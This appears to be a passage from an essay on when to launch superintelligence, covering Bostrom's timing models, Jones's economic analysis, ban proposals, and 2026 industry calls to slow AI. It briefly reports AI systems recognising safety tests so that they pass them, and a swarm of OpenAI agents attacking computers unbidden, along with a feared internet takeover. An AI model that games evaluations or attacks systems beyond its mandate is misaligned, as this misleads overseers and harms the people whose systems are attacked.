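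The calculation shows that lost time matters very little in itself, so the main reason to hurry is the danger of waiting. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would almost certainly be extinct after five thousand years, so the calculation doesn't mean people should wait ten million. Binder's timing model includes the same trade-off.

Someone who sees no loss in people never being born can reject this reasoning. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that a utilitarian who cares only about existing people should value speed as well as safety, because anyone who dies before the benefits arrive will miss them.

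### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows from this second view, which philosophers call "person-affecting". He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die without some medical breakthrough.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a safe superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

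(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 0.97

On these assumptions, launching superintelligence today would give people longer lives on average than never launching it, unless the risk of extinction was above 97%.

The threshold depends on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 33%. But even a small chance of a very long life keeps the threshold high. If a safe superintelligence had a one in ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, they would live 176 years on average, and the threshold would be 77%.

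When readers objected online, Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only what would raise life expectancy under its assumptions. He doesn't present a 97% risk as acceptable. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, although people could also wait. It also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, whereas few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. If later years count for less, at a rate Bostrom takes from health economics, the threshold drops to about 93%.

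### How long is it worth waiting?

A more useful model lets safety research lower the risk of a launch over time. Let m₀ be people's yearly chance of dying before the launch (2.5%), m₁ their chance after a successful one (0.07%), and r the rate at which the launch risk falls. Setting the derivative of life expectancy to zero shows that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

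This closely resembles Binder's condition, except that ordinary deaths replace the hazard to humanity. In the example used for Binder's model, a 20% launch risk fell by about a tenth each year. The best length of delay depends heavily on what one counts as a loss.

| Loss while waiting | Rate per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 30 years | 1% |
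| Humanity's extinction from other causes | 1% | 8 years | 9% |
| Deaths of people now alive | 2.5% | Less than a year | 19% |

Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and how quickly research is making it safer, but disagree by decades about when to launch it.

In Bostrom's formula, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% |
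|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

As in Binder's model, waiting is hardly worthwhile when progress is slow, and there is soon little left to wait for when it is fast. The longest waits come when progress is moderate and the starting risk is high.

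The best launch date also differs from person to person. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Someone with ten years left should accept an immediate launch, even if the risk were as high as 48%. Someone with sixty years left should wait about four years, when the risk will have fallen to 13%. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

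### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom doubts that safety research will advance at a steady rate. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how AGI will behave. Once they have it, they can test it in confinement and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

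Suppose launching AGI carries a 20% risk when it first becomes available. Researchers halve the risk in six months and cut it by another 30% over the following year, to 7%. After that it falls by only 5% a year. Someone alive at the start has an 80% chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits if AGI is launched immediately and about 90% if it is launched after eighteen months. Waiting ten more years would reduce the launch risk to about 4%, but 22% of the people still alive would die in the meantime, so the overall chance would fall to 72%.

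For many settings of Bostrom's model, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Speeding up the first stage can even be worthwhile, because the productive period of safety research then starts sooner.

Bostrom's plan to pause late depends heavily on how productive safety research is during the pause. In Gan's model, a late pause matches an early one only if safety research during it is about four times as productive. The plan in effect assumes an improvement of that kind, which nobody has measured. It also requires developers to stop just when deploying their system would be most profitable.

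His most elaborate version adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Such tests can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, though not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5% risk or an 80% risk. If it passes one test, the chance that it is the safer kind rises from 50% to 83%. But if a dangerous system can recognise the test and always passes it, a pass barely changes that chance, which becomes about 49%. The UK AI Security Institute could not rule out that the newer Claude models it studied had recognised its tests.

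### What the critics object to

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out. Bostrom's paper mostly favours an early launch, but if anyone calls that reckless, he can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. He left the impersonal view, which also counts future generations, for later work, and has since written that he may never do that work. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which question they answer first, especially if policymakers might act on the answer.

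Bostrom defends his focus on the person-affecting view by saying that he had already written about the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* and elsewhere, and that complicated ethical questions are easier to study one part at a time. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, but he argues that it is closer to how governments behave, since they spend far more on living citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. One reader replied that governments also plan for climate change and nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

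The results are sensitive to even a little concern for the future. Another reader reworked the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, this assumption lengthens the wait from about 9 years to 22 and lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

The same reader compared a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone with a policy of killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Both give the same average lifespan, and most people would find the second monstrous. Bostrom answered that carrying out a mass killing may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the second policy would have very unequal results. But the model leaves out one advantage of the second policy, which is that its survivors could have descendants.

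Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model maximises. He expects that few would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. This is a strong objection to using the model to guide policy, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong, and the people who would die during a delay have interests too.

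Bostrom considers ways of extending life other than superintelligence, though several readers wanted more attention to them. They can change his answer a great deal. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence, because their risk of death over that time would be about what they now face in less than ten years. But he treats such a breakthrough as a special case and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

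### Is wealth worth the risk?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies a similar trade-off in which the main benefit is higher income. He asks how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. In his basic example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year. He assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year.

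Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the gain in consumption exceeds the expected loss of life. If a year of life is worth v times a year's consumption, that means

0.01 × v < 0.10, or v < 10

People value their lives more as they get richer, so v rises from 6, and society should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use this measure.

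| γ | Time before stopping | Consumption by then | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 years | 2.3 times higher | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times higher | 2% |

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, which limits the extinction risk that wealth can justify. With γ at 2 and Jones's value of life, even infinite wealth would justify a one-off risk of only about 14%. With γ at exactly 1, there is no ceiling, and enough wealth could justify any risk short of certainty. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that people's tolerance for risk also falls sharply when γ is above 1. In some of their cases, a typical person would rather not develop AI that can do all human work.

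Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central estimate of γ is 1.5, so higher incomes alone look like a poor reason to risk extinction. Longer lives are a much better reason, as Jones also found. An extra car means little to someone who owns ten, but an extra year of life is worth more to a rich person than to a poor one. If people value each year equally, doubling lifespans would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%, even with no increase in wealth. Much of the difference between the economists' cautious results and Bostrom's bolder ones therefore comes from whether they expect AI to provide wealth or extra years of life.

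### Proposals for a ban

Yudkowsky once hoped to build friendly AI as soon as possible and now wants a worldwide ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that countries should outlaw advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. As Bostrom notes, the treaty they propose would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They hope genetic engineering could first produce people intelligent enough to do it safely.

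Pessimism about AI doesn't by itself imply a permanent ban. If the launch risk starts at 99% but falls by 5% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is 22 years. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that answer because the launch risk would still be 32%. If the aim is humanity's survival and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the best wait is 77 years, which reduces the launch risk to 2%. A permanent ban makes sense only if the launch risk is extremely high and research can hardly reduce it, or if people can find another way to make the world safe.

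Other proposals specify how a ban would end. A statement published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, and since signed by more than 100,000 people, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. The second condition resembles Häggström's demand for consent. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). His bill had not become law by early December 2026.

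### The call to pace the frontier

Most recent proposals from inside the industry are for a slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes a similar request from OpenAI soon afterwards. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but didn't ask for an immediate one.

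Häggström had worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to press ahead. But on September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

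His plan has three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify that everyone complies.

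Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay the same day. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks said, their calls were an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to keep the American lead over China, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

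China's government was also hostile to Amodei's plan to slow AI. He had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes the commerce ministry calling this "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". One Chinese analyst pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The state-backed Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026).

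The Chinese critics found a real tension in the plan. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If they are six months ahead, the second step can't provide even one extra year. Chip restrictions might lengthen the lead, but they make China less likely to join the third step, which could provide much more time.

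CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) report that the United States and China started an official dialogue on AI at a summit in late September but did not resolve their competition over technology.

Meanwhile, progress has been speeding up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This suggests that the calls for a slowdown had not yet produced one. It doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise, because the only step it had committed to take alone was to let the evaluators in. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list competition and the pursuit of profit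 among the obstacles to a slowdown.

Companies also need to agree on what to slow. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) describes measurements that OpenAI and Anthropic have shared of "pretraining loss", which is how badly a model predicts data it hasn't seen. Models with lower loss are usually more capable. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss and scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results, so a limit on pretraining alone would have missed it. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that the companies still disagree about how to measure progress and when to slow it.

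### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He gives no probabilities, so the list can't show that pauses are a bad idea overall. Advocates of a pause can answer several of his points, but fixing one problem often makes another worse.

Pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Amodei agrees that a pause in 2023 would have had this problem. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so extra time is now worth having.

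Another danger is that computer hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Anthropic has raised a version of this worry about limits on pretraining. As Lorica explains, companies might use the time to find better training methods, or rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares would prevent the sudden advance by restricting chips and banning research into algorithms. But governments would then have to monitor computers and researchers worldwide, which increases another danger on Bostrom's list, that enforcement leads towards totalitarianism. With weaker enforcement, the work might continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

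A ban that exempts national security could move AI into military programmes, where outsiders would know less about it. An international ban that also covers governments would avoid this, but Bostrom thinks it is the kind most likely to become permanent, because nobody anywhere could continue the work. By his 2002 definition, never developing advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe. A pause that lowers the risk of catastrophe at launch from 20% to 10% would therefore improve humanity's chances as long as the probability of its becoming permanent is below about 11%.

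Calls for a pause may also discredit the people who make them if governments ignore the calls and nothing terrible happens. Amodei took this risk by naming a period of 6 to 12 months, although he wrote only that a swarm could become capable of taking over the internet in that time. However, Bostrom accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

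He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new government powers and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading developers are only a few months apart, so this would provide little time. If American and Chinese projects were equally close to building a dangerous system, he suggests both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.
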